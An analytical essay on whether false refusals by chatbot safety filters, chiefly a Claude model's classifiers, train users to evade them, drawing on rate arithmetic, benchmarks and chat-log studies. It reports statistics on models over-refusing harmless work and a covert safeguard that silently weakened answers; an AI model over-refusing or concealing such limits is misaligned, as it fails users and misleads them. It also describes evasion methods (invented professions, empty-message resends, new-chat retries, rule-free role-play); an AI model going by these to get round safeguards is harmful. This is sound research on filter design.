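# How false positives train ordinary users in filter evasion

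## False refusals and the claim that they teach evasion

Safety filters are automated checks that block, decline or downgrade potentially harmful chatbot requests or posts on online platforms. A filter produces a false positive when it treats permitted content as forbidden. The user then gets a false refusal, which means the system declines a harmless request, blocks it, or passes it to a weaker model. One worry about strict filters is that these errors teach people to evade them. Someone who has to work a harmless question past a filter may learn how to get other questions past it. If enough people learn this, a developer who blocks harmless requests out of caution ends up with a less effective filter. This worry is plausible, but it is a causal claim with several parts, any of which could be false.

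Minton (2026), in *‘There be Dragons’*, described a fairly typical false refusal. Minton was working on a story with Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026, and wanted the dragons to make biological sense. Minton suggested real apex predators as a source of ideas. When the model began searching for information on them, the biology filter fired, and Claude Opus, a less capable model from the same company, took over the conversation. Minton asked Opus to comment on the episode, then switched back to Fable for a last word. The filter fired again, and did so once more when Minton retried. Minton published the whole exchange on a blog and concluded that the guardrails were perhaps "a bit too sensitive".

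Minton retried, failed and complained in public, but did not disguise anything. Whether other people in that position learn to deceive filters depends on what the filter does to them and what they try next.

### How a filter comes to block a harmless request

Fable's filter relies on classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a safeguarded task. In simplified form, a classifier gives each request x a score s(x), which is higher for requests that look more dangerous, and the filter fires when s(x) reaches a threshold t. A false positive is a harmless request with s(x) ≥ t, and a false negative is a harmful request with s(x) < t, which goes through. Lowering t catches more harmful and harmless requests, while raising it catches fewer of both. To reduce both errors at once, a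 developer needs a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly.

*Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly the scores of harmful and harmless prompts can overlap. The test used Llama 2, which refuses because of its own training rather than a separate classifier, and took its probability of refusing as the score. The prompts were a mix of harmful ones and harmless ones that only sound harmful, like "how to kill a mosquito". The score ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With a score like that, any threshold will refuse some harmless prompts, allow some harmful ones, or both. Llama 2 is an old model and newer ones separate the two groups better, but they still face this tradeoff.

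Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A novelist whose question about predators is blocked can't see that margin, so the model seems to have misunderstood the question.

People can also disagree about what counts as harmless. An and colleagues labelled their 3,260 test prompts by hand, 2,069 as harmless and 1,191 as controversial, meaning that people could reasonably disagree about them or that the user might well have bad intentions. They treat refusing a harmless prompt as a bug and refusing a controversial one as the developer's preference. This is a sensible way to grade a model, but it is less useful for predicting how users will behave, since a person whose controversial question is refused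 may feel just as wronged as Minton did, even though the filter worked as its makers intended.

A block can be a refusal, in which the system declines to answer; a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead; or a removal, in which a platform takes down a user's post. The form affects what people do next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its apps fall back to Opus automatically by default, and the conversation stays there until the user switches back. The user gets an answer without doing anything, so accepting the fallback takes the least effort. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses, and the app offers to let the user edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to the weaker model.

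### Repair and evasion

Rewording a request after a block can be either repair or evasion. Repair means truthfully rewording a permitted request so that the filter scores it correctly. Evasion means disguising a request, or misstating its purpose, so that the filter fails to recognise it.

A pharmacist who is blocked after asking which two medicines are dangerous together might repair the request by adding a sentence about the reason for asking. If someone who is not a pharmacist types the same sentence, that is evasion, even if the person is merely curious. The classifier receives the same text in both cases, and so does a researcher who later reads the logs, so counting reworded prompts is not a way to count evasions.

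The curious person who invents a profession is the important case for the claim that false refusals teach evasion. The request is harmless, and the person probably is too, but they have now practised misleading a filter and could also use the same tactic for a request that the filter should stop. A user who only ever repairs their requests has instead practised explaining them clearly.

Anthropic's own help page recommends rewording flagged requests. It notes that a flagged request may trigger the filter again for as long as it remains in the conversation, and that "editing your previous message before retrying often helps". A wide safety margin also makes it harder to tell evasion from legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a reported bypass that reached only routine defensive security work, which the filter had been blocking out of caution.

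### Five links between a false refusal and a habit of evasion

For false refusals to train ordinary users in evasion, five things have to happen.

1. Exposure: people meet false refusals.
2. Retry: they try again in a different way instead of stopping.
3. Success: the new attempt gets through.
4. Carry-over: they keep the skill and use it elsewhere, including on requests that a filter blocks for good reason.
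5. Spread: they pass it on.

To estimate the share of people who reach carry-over, multiply the shares who pass each stage up to that point. If half the people at each stage went on to the next (an invented figure), one in sixteen would end up with a skill they reuse. This calculation doesn't work for spread, because one person who posts a workaround can supply many people who never met a false refusal. Spread also weakens the case against false positives, since the person who posted the workaround may have been a hobbyist or an attacker who would have looked for it anyway.

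There is plenty of direct evidence that ordinary people encounter false refusals. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*, reported that users began complaining almost as soon as Fable 5 came out, some of them about questions at the level of a child's biology homework. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a June 2026 article from The Register, describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Such reports don't establish how often false refusals happen, because people who get a normal answer rarely write about it.

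There is direct evidence on retrying, but not much of it. Given nearly the same prompt, the same chatbot model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing conversations that began with a refusal to near-identical ones that began with an answer and checking whether the user sent another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and chat log that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. In one of those six, a set of GPT-3.5 conversations, the estimate was an 8-point increase, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who retried the refused request. That estimate is weak evidence, because its range of uncertainty ran from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise.

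The study provides limited evidence about evasion for two reasons. Kireyev kept only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so justified refusals and false ones are mixed together. Kireyev also counted any further message as continuing the conversation, whether it was a rewording, a protest or a change of subject.

Retrying can also be difficult and expensive. To reword a request well, a person needs some idea of what triggered the filter. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts asking Fable to plan a rewrite of a genomics program in another programming language. The filter flagged the request at once, and Patro's first reaction was to wonder why. Wright noted at the launch that blocked prompts still used up tokens, the units in which users pay for a model, and that Fable's tokens cost twice as much as those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic later stopped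 charging for requests blocked before any output, except in biology and two other categories, where it kept the charge to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Users who are rewording harmless requests in those categories also pay for blocked attempts.

Anthropic, itself a developer, says in its advice about editing that rewording often works, but Minton's two failures show that going back does not always work. Kireyev's design implies that if a model refuses a prompt once and answers a near-copy another time, some retries succeed by luck. A user who changed a few words in between will naturally credit the new wording. People could therefore learn tricks that do nothing, which is poor training in evasion. This luck comes from randomness in the model's own answers, so a separate classifier that always gives the same text the same score would not produce it.

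But a classifier can also mislead users about what triggered a block. Fable's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so Anthropic warns that a block may come from content the user never typed. Minton's block followed searches that the model had started by itself. Someone who keeps rewriting a message when an attached file caused the block learns very little about the filter.

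The claim that people who reword harmless requests go on to disguise forbidden ones rests on analogy. Direct evidence would have to follow the same people from one to the other, and the reports from June 2026 cover only the harmless requests. The analogy is to research on computer warnings and workplace security, where people who meet too many pointless demands start to work around the useful ones as well. The evidence that workarounds spread between users is partly direct and partly by analogy. Users of AI systems do share their refusals, and a Reddit thread of complaints about Fable was filling up within hours of the launch. But complaints can circulate widely without any workaround attached. The closer precedent for ordinary users passing on workarounds is social media, where people trade guesses about how hidden moderation works.

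### Legitimacy as a second route

False refusals might also lead people to evasion without any practice at it, by weakening the filter's legitimacy. Legitimacy is the belief that a rule-maker is entitled to be obeyed, apart from fear of penalties. Someone who sees a filter as legitimate may leave a block alone even when a way around it is easy to find, and someone who no longer does may look for one. While the five links describe how false refusals teach users to evade a filter, a loss of legitimacy could make users willing to try even if no retry has ever worked for them.

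An and colleagues warn that false refusals can turn users against the values that safety training exists to protect, though they offer this as a reason to study the problem and did not measure it. In speckx's Hacker News thread *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one commenter made a complaint about fairness, saying that a determined attacker rewrites the prompt and gets through, while a security researcher trying to read a blog post gets blocked. Anyone who believes that has little reason to cooperate with the filter.

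The sharpest loss of trust over Fable came from a safeguard that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model's technical documentation disclosed a safeguard that would weaken answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and policy specialists objected within hours, and one of them, Dean Ball, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. These professionals objected more to the concealment than to errors, and Goldman's account gives no sign that they tried to evade the filter.

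Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, is also relevant to the five links. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, whereas it could release hidden ones faster and target them more narrowly. People can learn from a block they see, but they learn nothing from a hidden one until they discover it, and then they trust the developer less.

### What people do instead

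Most alternatives to evasion take less effort. The simplest is to accept the block, which an automatic fallback encourages. Some people may not mind. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met refusals when seeking that support. The users rated the psychological effect of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Their average was 3.64, slightly on the harmful side of the midpoint. This may be too low, because many of the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which lean towards bad experiences.

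Users can also give up before asking anything. A genomics researcher commenting under natolambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* wrote, "I won't even try to talk to Fable". Such self-censorship is hard to count because questions nobody types leave no record in a log, and it lowers the apparent number of false refusals.

Other users switch products. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter who does security research said the Chinese model DeepSeek was the only one that would answer questions about vulnerabilities directly. Switching to get a harmless request answered doesn't involve deceiving a filter or teach the user how to do so. But a person who takes a forbidden request to a product with weaker safeguards gets what evasion would have given them without needing any skill, and the developer of the stricter filter sees only that a customer has left.

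Users also complain. After Fable's launch they filed a run of bug reports with Anthropic, including one about a refusal to help edit a security specialist's résumé. For a developer, this is close to the opposite of evasion, because a report exposes a false positive that a user who quietly works around it would leave in place for the next person. Anthropic asks for such reports because they help it narrow the safeguards. The same user can respond in both ways, though. In one episode, Minton accepted help from Opus, went back to Fable twice and then complained. A study that recorded only one outcome per user would miss most of that.

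## Counting how often ordinary users are wrongly refused

The complaints after Fable 5's launch show that people are wrongly refused, but not how many people or how often. Anyone deciding whether to change a filter needs rates, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter flags. The share of blocked requests that are harmless is a different rate, and it can be close to 100% even when the false positive rate is tiny.

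### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2% of its blocks are correct. If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.05%, the filter still blocks 95 harmful requests but only about 500 harmless ones, and about 16% of its blocks are correct. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless.

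In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, h the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, then:

share of blocks that are right = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

In this example, f, the share of harmless requests that are blocked, would have to fall to about one in 10,500 before half the blocks were correct. Catching more harmful requests would barely help, because catching all of them would add only five correct blocks.

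A developer worried about biological weapons might still gladly accept 5,000 false refusals to stop 95 dangerous requests. But almost everyone the filter refuses has done nothing wrong. If users reworded and retried just one in fifty of the 5,000 harmless requests, those 100 retries would outnumber the 95 harmful requests the filter had stopped. So most of the rewording in a log can come from harmless requests, even if every attacker retries and hardly anyone else does.

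### How often one person meets a false refusal

A person who sends n harmless requests, each with the same chance f of a false positive, has this chance of at least one false refusal:

1 − (1 − f)^n

A user who makes 300 requests a month, or about ten a day, has a 78% chance of at least one false refusal that month if the filter's false positive rate is 0.5%. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is 14% for the month but 83% over a year of 3,600 requests. For a regular user, then, the better filter mostly postpones the first false refusal. It has a larger effect on repetition, reducing the expected number of false refusals in a year from 18 to about two. The improvement therefore does a lot if people need repeated practice to learn evasion, but little if one bad experience is enough to change how they treat a filter.

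The formula assumes that every user runs the same risk, but risk varies between users. Suppose instead that 5% of users have jobs in which the filter wrongly flags a tenth of their requests, and that it never flags anyone else. The average is still 0.5%, but only 5% of users meet a false refusal in a given month, at around 30 each. With the risk spread evenly, 78% of users met one or two. Because the average is the same in both cases, we can't tell from a published average whether ordinary users are getting any practice in evasion.

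### What benchmarks of harmless prompts measure

Outside researchers usually estimate false refusals with collections of prompts that look dangerous but aren't. XSTest, the oldest well-known collection, has 250 safe prompts written by hand. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill a process" (programmers' jargon for stopping a program), with unsafe prompts. A model that reacts to the word alone will get one of the two wrong. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts across ten categories, a size made possible by using language models to write them.

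An and colleagues generated the prompts in PHTest, their hand-labelled set, piece by piece. They chose text that read naturally and made a target model more likely to refuse. They kept the likelihood of refusal from getting too high, because the prompts a model was most certain to refuse tended to be harmful. They then used GPT-4 to filter out incoherent prompts.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find harmless prompts that other models refuse. One model wrote a prompt that seemed unsafe, a second judged whether it really was, and a pool of other models tried to answer it. The prompt was kept only if at least one model in the pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators then reviewed the test set of about 1,100 prompts.

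Prompts get into PHTest and FalseReject because models refuse them, so the scores depend heavily on how hard the makers searched for such prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran the same group of models on several of these collections. The average refusal rate was about 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest, 14% on PHTest and 40% on FalseReject. Because the rate varies so much with the collection, none of these numbers can be the rate at which the models refuse harmless requests in daily use.

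To estimate a model's everyday false positive rate from a benchmark, one also needs to know what share of everyday requests resemble the benchmark's prompts. If one request in a thousand resembles a FalseReject prompt, and the model refuses 30% of those, they add 0.03 percentage points to the rate. If one in twenty does, they add 1.5 points. The benchmarks don't measure that share, and it will differ between a homework app and a hospital.

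The scores also go out of date quickly. In 2024 An and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 refused 70% of PHTest's harmless prompts, while its successor, Claude 3 Sonnet, refused 34%. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of FalseReject's test prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six newer models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest but between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject. They now rarely refuse prompts like XSTest's "kill a process", but they still refuse many of FalseReject's prompts, which other models helped to select.

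Jordan also counted blocks by a provider's classifier separately from refusals by the model, which many tests don't do. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the failures came from the classifier, so a developer who tests the model without it would miss most of them.

### What developers report from live traffic

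Developers can avoid the selection problem by measuring their own traffic. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes their successor. Anthropic also gave an early figure for Fable 5, which has much broader filters, in its launch announcement.

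| Filter | Reported rate | Counted in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all weapons of mass destruction | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic | Sharma and colleagues |
| Improved 2025 version, same scope | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic | Sharma and colleagues |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above the unfiltered model | 5,000 sampled conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
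| Successor, December 2025 | 0.05% | queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | under 5% | sessions | Anthropic |

The figures in the first four rows fall towards zero, and much of that progress is real. The prototype was never a practical product, because its designers prioritized robustness and accepted that it would refuse nearly half of all requests. But the fall from 1.74% to 0.38 points came with a narrower scope, since the second filter covered only chemical weapons.

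The 0.38-point increase also rests on only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant. Rare errors take large samples to measure. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no flags in n harmless requests can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 harmless requests without a single flag.

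Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. I would be wary of that comparison if the older figure was indeed measured on conversations and the newer one on individual queries.

If a typical conversation had eight queries, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean flags in about 0.4% of conversations, which would be no improvement over the older design. Cunningham and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by measuring the older and newer designs the same way. The older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop to 0.05% was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

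Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every query the system flagged, correctly or not. This makes little difference because harmful requests are so rare. If a filter flags 500 requests in a million and only 100 of the million are harmful, at least 400 of the flags are mistakes. The overall flag rate is therefore a slightly high estimate of the false positive rate, and it can be calculated without reading users' conversations.

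Fable 5's figure is per session, so it has to be converted to a rate per request before it can be compared with the others. If a session contains ten equally risky requests, a fallback in 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests, ten times the rate of the filter from December 2025. Someone who opens 30 such sessions a month has a nearly four in five chance of meeting at least one fallback. Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback could be true whether most regular users meet one every month or a minority of users meet nearly all of them.

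### What an 85% reduction means

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier on a rewritten set of rules and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. Total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, but by only 7% on its developer platform. If the other filters behaved as before, biology must have caused nearly 80% of the fallbacks on Claude.ai before the update, but only about 8% of those on the developer platform.

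The meaning of the 85% also shifted as people repeated it. The August announcement applied it to biology fallbacks in general, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that readers could expect 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. The August update still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so a virologist encouraged by the Axios figure may have seen almost no drop in interventions.

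Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter raised a similar problem. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the filter, but elsewhere in the same announcement it described the 60% as a drop in false positives. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. The filter was supposed to block those searches under the old rules, so blocking them was not a false positive. Users get fewer refusals either way, but a developer who wants to know whether a classifier has become more accurate has to score the old and new versions against the same rules.

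False positive rates can also rise. In June an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Any report of a measured rate should therefore include the date and the classifier version.

### Who gets the false refusals

In tests from June 2026, how often Fable 5 refused or fell back varied widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected several of the results. The model fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a broad index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. It refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI.

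*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test, found the same divide in ordinary exam questions. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The evidence is weak because the author is anonymous and the test used few questions per subject. A true block rate of 6% could still produce zero blocks in 45 questions. But chance is unlikely to explain the biology result, which also fits Anthropic's account of having blocked almost the whole subject at launch. The filter blocked 11 of 15 virology questions, fewer than in high-school biology, so asking elementary questions did not protect students from being refused.

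Wrongful refusals were just as bad in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, leaving only six responses to score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 attempted the full task. The August update should have helped, because Anthropic said it would give healthcare professionals more support with clinical work.

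Researchers who design proteins had this problem before Fable existed. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks for *RefusalBench*, each in three versions with much the same wording. The target is an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the second, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls in the third. In May 2026 they ran the tasks on 19 models. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and three models refused more than half of the benign versions.

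Refusal rate alone did not show how well a model distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the benign versions from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without getting any better at detecting the dangerous tasks, which suggests that most of its extra refusals were of harmless work.

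Programmers can trigger a cybersecurity filter without doing any security work. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether models can simulate environments in text, including games and code. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items, while Fable 5.1, which has newer filters, refused 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 code items (71%) but only 11 of the 334 games. Across all models, more than 99% of refusals cited cybersecurity restrictions. For security professionals, some of these blocks are still policy, because Anthropic continues to redirect requests for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

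A false refusal also tends to disrupt these professionals' work more. Many of them run automated multi-step jobs, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole run. If each of 20 steps had a 5% chance of a false refusal, almost two thirds of the runs would fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. On the developer platform, Fable 5 refused flagged requests unless the developer had turned on fallback to a weaker model. The biomedical study recorded 1,945 refusals there and no fallback answers.

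For the claim that false refusals teach evasion, their concentration among certain users matters more than the average rate. A toxicologist may get several false refusals in one morning, each on a subject they know well enough to describe in many ways, whereas a novelist may get one in a month and forget it. If people learn evasion through practice, specialists should learn it first, and a survey of typical users could miss them almost entirely.

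Specialists are also the people most likely to drop out of the public figures. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give security staff and life scientists looser safeguards once it has checked who they are. As they join these programmes, the average false positive rate on the ordinary product will fall, even if its filter treats the remaining users exactly as before.

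## Observing what users do after a refusal

Chat logs are the most direct record of what users do after a false refusal, and researchers need that record to estimate how many go on to practise evasion, because the rate of false refusals alone is not enough. Two public collections are open to outside researchers. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models on a website in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations held in 2023 on a research site where users could pick from many models.

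### Coding the next message

Researchers quantify a log by "coding" it, or sorting its messages into categories. They first decide which of the model's responses are refusals, then compare the user's next message with the refused request and give it a code. Six codes cover most of the behavior relevant to evasion.

| Code | What the user does | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Gives up on the request | No further message, or a new topic |
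| Repeat | Sends the same request again | The same words, or an empty message |
| Repair | Rewords a permitted request truthfully | New wording or an added explanation |
| Evade | Disguises the request or misstates its purpose | New wording or an added explanation, sometimes with an obvious trick |
| Argue | Objects to the refusal | A complaint with no new information |
| Leave | Takes the request to another product | No further message |

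Logs can't distinguish all six behaviors. Someone who takes a request to another chatbot leaves the same record as someone who gives up, and an invented explanation can match a truthful one word for word. Logs also leave out people's reasons. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected participants' own notes alongside their transcripts, and one participant wrote that after a long coding session it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". The problem in that session was poor answers rather than a refusal, but without the note, someone classifying the transcript would have seen only that the conversation ended.

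Even identifying refusals is uncertain. Kireyev had two AI models judge whether each first response was a refusal, and they agreed on 89% of the responses. In one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, though, the second judge classed as answers 82% of the responses that the first had classed as refusals. Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o-mini often gave soft refusals, which decline a request but still offer some help.

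Results also depend on how a study defines its categories. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat follow-ups to all kinds of responses, and about 43% were new attempts at an earlier request. Kireyev looked only at the next message users sent after the model answered a somewhat risky prompt, and put 83% in a category for repeating or refining the previous request. The samples differ, and so do the definitions. The 2025 paper counts a second translation task as a new request even when it closely resembles the first. A "retry" share from one study therefore can't be compared with a share from another.

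### Why coders disagree about repair and evasion

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 80% of reworded prompts as repair and 20% as evasion. They would agree on 68% by chance, so if they agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.5.

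O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched WildChat's programming conversations for signs that users expected abilities the chatbot lacked, such as opening a web page. Agreement between coders started at a kappa of 0.52. It rose to 0.62 after the researchers dropped the codes that required too much guessing about what users believed, and to 0.72 after they discussed the remaining disagreements and tightened the rules. Some disagreements arose because a coder had overlooked a sentence in a long conversation. Others were about users' intentions, and those never fully went away. For example, someone who asks a text-only chatbot for a picture may expect one or may just be testing it.

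Repair and evasion are even harder to tell apart, because coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. They might all mark "I'm a nurse" as repair, even when the user made it up. Checking the claim requires information from outside the log, such as a verified account or an interview, so better instructions for coders won't fix this.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) use a scheme that requires less judgment from coders. They sort possible user replies to an unhelpful answer into seven moves. In three, the user supplies something new: a harmless purpose, the same request restated around that purpose, or a related question that serves it. In two, the user objects or rephrases without adding anything. The last two are fillers such as "I see, okay". A coder can see that a message gives a purpose without judging whether the purpose is real.

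Zheng and colleagues used these moves to write the user's side of 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models. Each simulated user had a harmless purpose, so the explanations were true by design. The models' first responses contained 10.5% to 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. The total reached 37.0% to 75.2% in conversations where the user explained the purpose at some point, and 15.3% to 49.6% where the user only objected, rephrased or stalled.

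Explaining oneself therefore works better than arguing, which helps users repair a false refusal. But a model usually can't check the explanation, and in all 14 models the harmfulness of the worst response also rose more when the user gave a purpose than when they didn't. A person who tries several approaches after a false refusal may well discover that giving a reason works best, but that is also the easiest form of repair to turn into evasion.

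### What people send next

The fullest figures on real users come from an appendix to Kireyev's study. An AI judge classified every message that users sent right after a refusal in the 13 main sets of conversations, along with a sample of 2,000 messages sent after an answer. The first two columns of figures below leave out empty messages. The last column, calculated from Kireyev's counts, shows shares of all 22,242 refused conversations, including those in which the user never wrote again.

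| Next step | Messages after a refusal | Messages after an answer | All refused conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases | 58.3% | 82.8% | 6.9% |
| Uses jailbreak tactics or escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Sends an empty message | left out | left out | 1.8% |
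| Sends nothing more | left out | left out | 86.3% |

By far the most common response to a refusal was to send nothing more. A fifth of the users who wrote again turned to jailbreak tactics, but these cases made up only about one in 43 refused conversations.

The jump from 6.5% to 19.5% also exaggerates the effect of a refusal. A refusal drives away many users who would otherwise have continued, and those who remain are probably more determined. Kireyev's figures for one version of GPT-4 Turbo imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, and that about 27% would have done so if the model had answered the same prompts. If the shares in the table held for that model, just under 3% of refused users would have tried jailbreak tactics, compared with just under 2% if they had received an answer, a difference of about one extra attempt per hundred refusals.

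These numbers could be too low, because the judge's jailbreak category covers conspicuous tactics such as threats, manipulation and telling the model to play a character without rules. Someone who politely claims a job they don't have would probably be counted as rephrasing. The 6.9% who retried or rephrased therefore include users who repeated the request, users who honestly clarified it and users who quietly evaded the filter, in unknown proportions.

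They could also be too high for ordinary users of a commercial chatbot. Kireyev warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers. WildChat users had no accounts to lose by trying a jailbreak. The sample also mixes justified refusals with false ones, so some of the people who turned to jailbreaks had been refused for good reason. A study of false refusals would need someone to check each refused request and keep only the harmless ones.

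Most of the empty messages came from one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, where they made up 41% of the messages after a refusal. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check Kireyev found that the model often then produced what it had just refused. These users had found a way past refusals that relied on chance rather than on disguising the request.

### Retries in a new conversation

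Kireyev's method counts users as having stopped if they try again in a new chat. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found a way to detect such retries in WildChat. They collected 275,635 prompts asking for stories and grouped those with similar wording. Within each group, they linked every prompt to the earlier prompt it most resembled, producing 24,291 "edit trees" of successive versions. About 94% of the linked prompts came from a different conversation than the earlier prompt they most resembled.

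The 94% figure is the share of detected retries that happened in new conversations. The method finds prompts that people copied and edited, but it misses short follow-ups such as "try again, but shorter", which share little wording with the original. Still, since people do retry in new conversations, some of the 86% who sent nothing more after a refusal had probably not given up.

After a refusal of a sensitive prompt, 17% of the prompts that followed were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after a response that wasn't a refusal. For the average user, about 36% of repeats after a refusal avoided another one. Among users who had repeated prompts both in the same conversation and in a new one, 28% of repeats in a new conversation avoided another refusal, compared with 7% in the same conversation.

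If unchanged text gets through about 36% of the time, many users who reword a prompt and succeed would have succeeded without the change. These users could credit their new wording when they were just lucky.

Deshmukh and colleagues also checked whether refusals kept people trying. Users who wrote both sexually explicit and other stories made edit trees that were 1.78 times as large for the explicit ones. The models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the rest, but even among trees with no refusals, the explicit ones were 1.54 times as large. People kept returning to that subject without being refused. Anyone who counts persistent rewording in a log could mistakenly attribute it to refusals, on any subject that filters often block.

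### What refused users report

Interviews can reveal motives that logs don't record. After surveying 53 people, Tang and colleagues interviewed ten mental health professionals and six people who used chatbots for mental health support. One user had told a chatbot that alcohol was more tiring with age, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and suggested a doctor. This clear false refusal left the user feeling watched and wondering how the company might use the information. Another described feeling shame the first time a chatbot called a subject inappropriate.

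That second user preferred hard refusals, which decline outright, to soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. The user explained that hard refusals are "easy to identify", so users can tell that something they said is "tripping the system". Over time, the same user had also learned to recognise the stock phrases of soft refusals. This is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of learning that evasion would need. A user who can tell when a filter fires, and roughly why, can more easily repair a request or disguise one.

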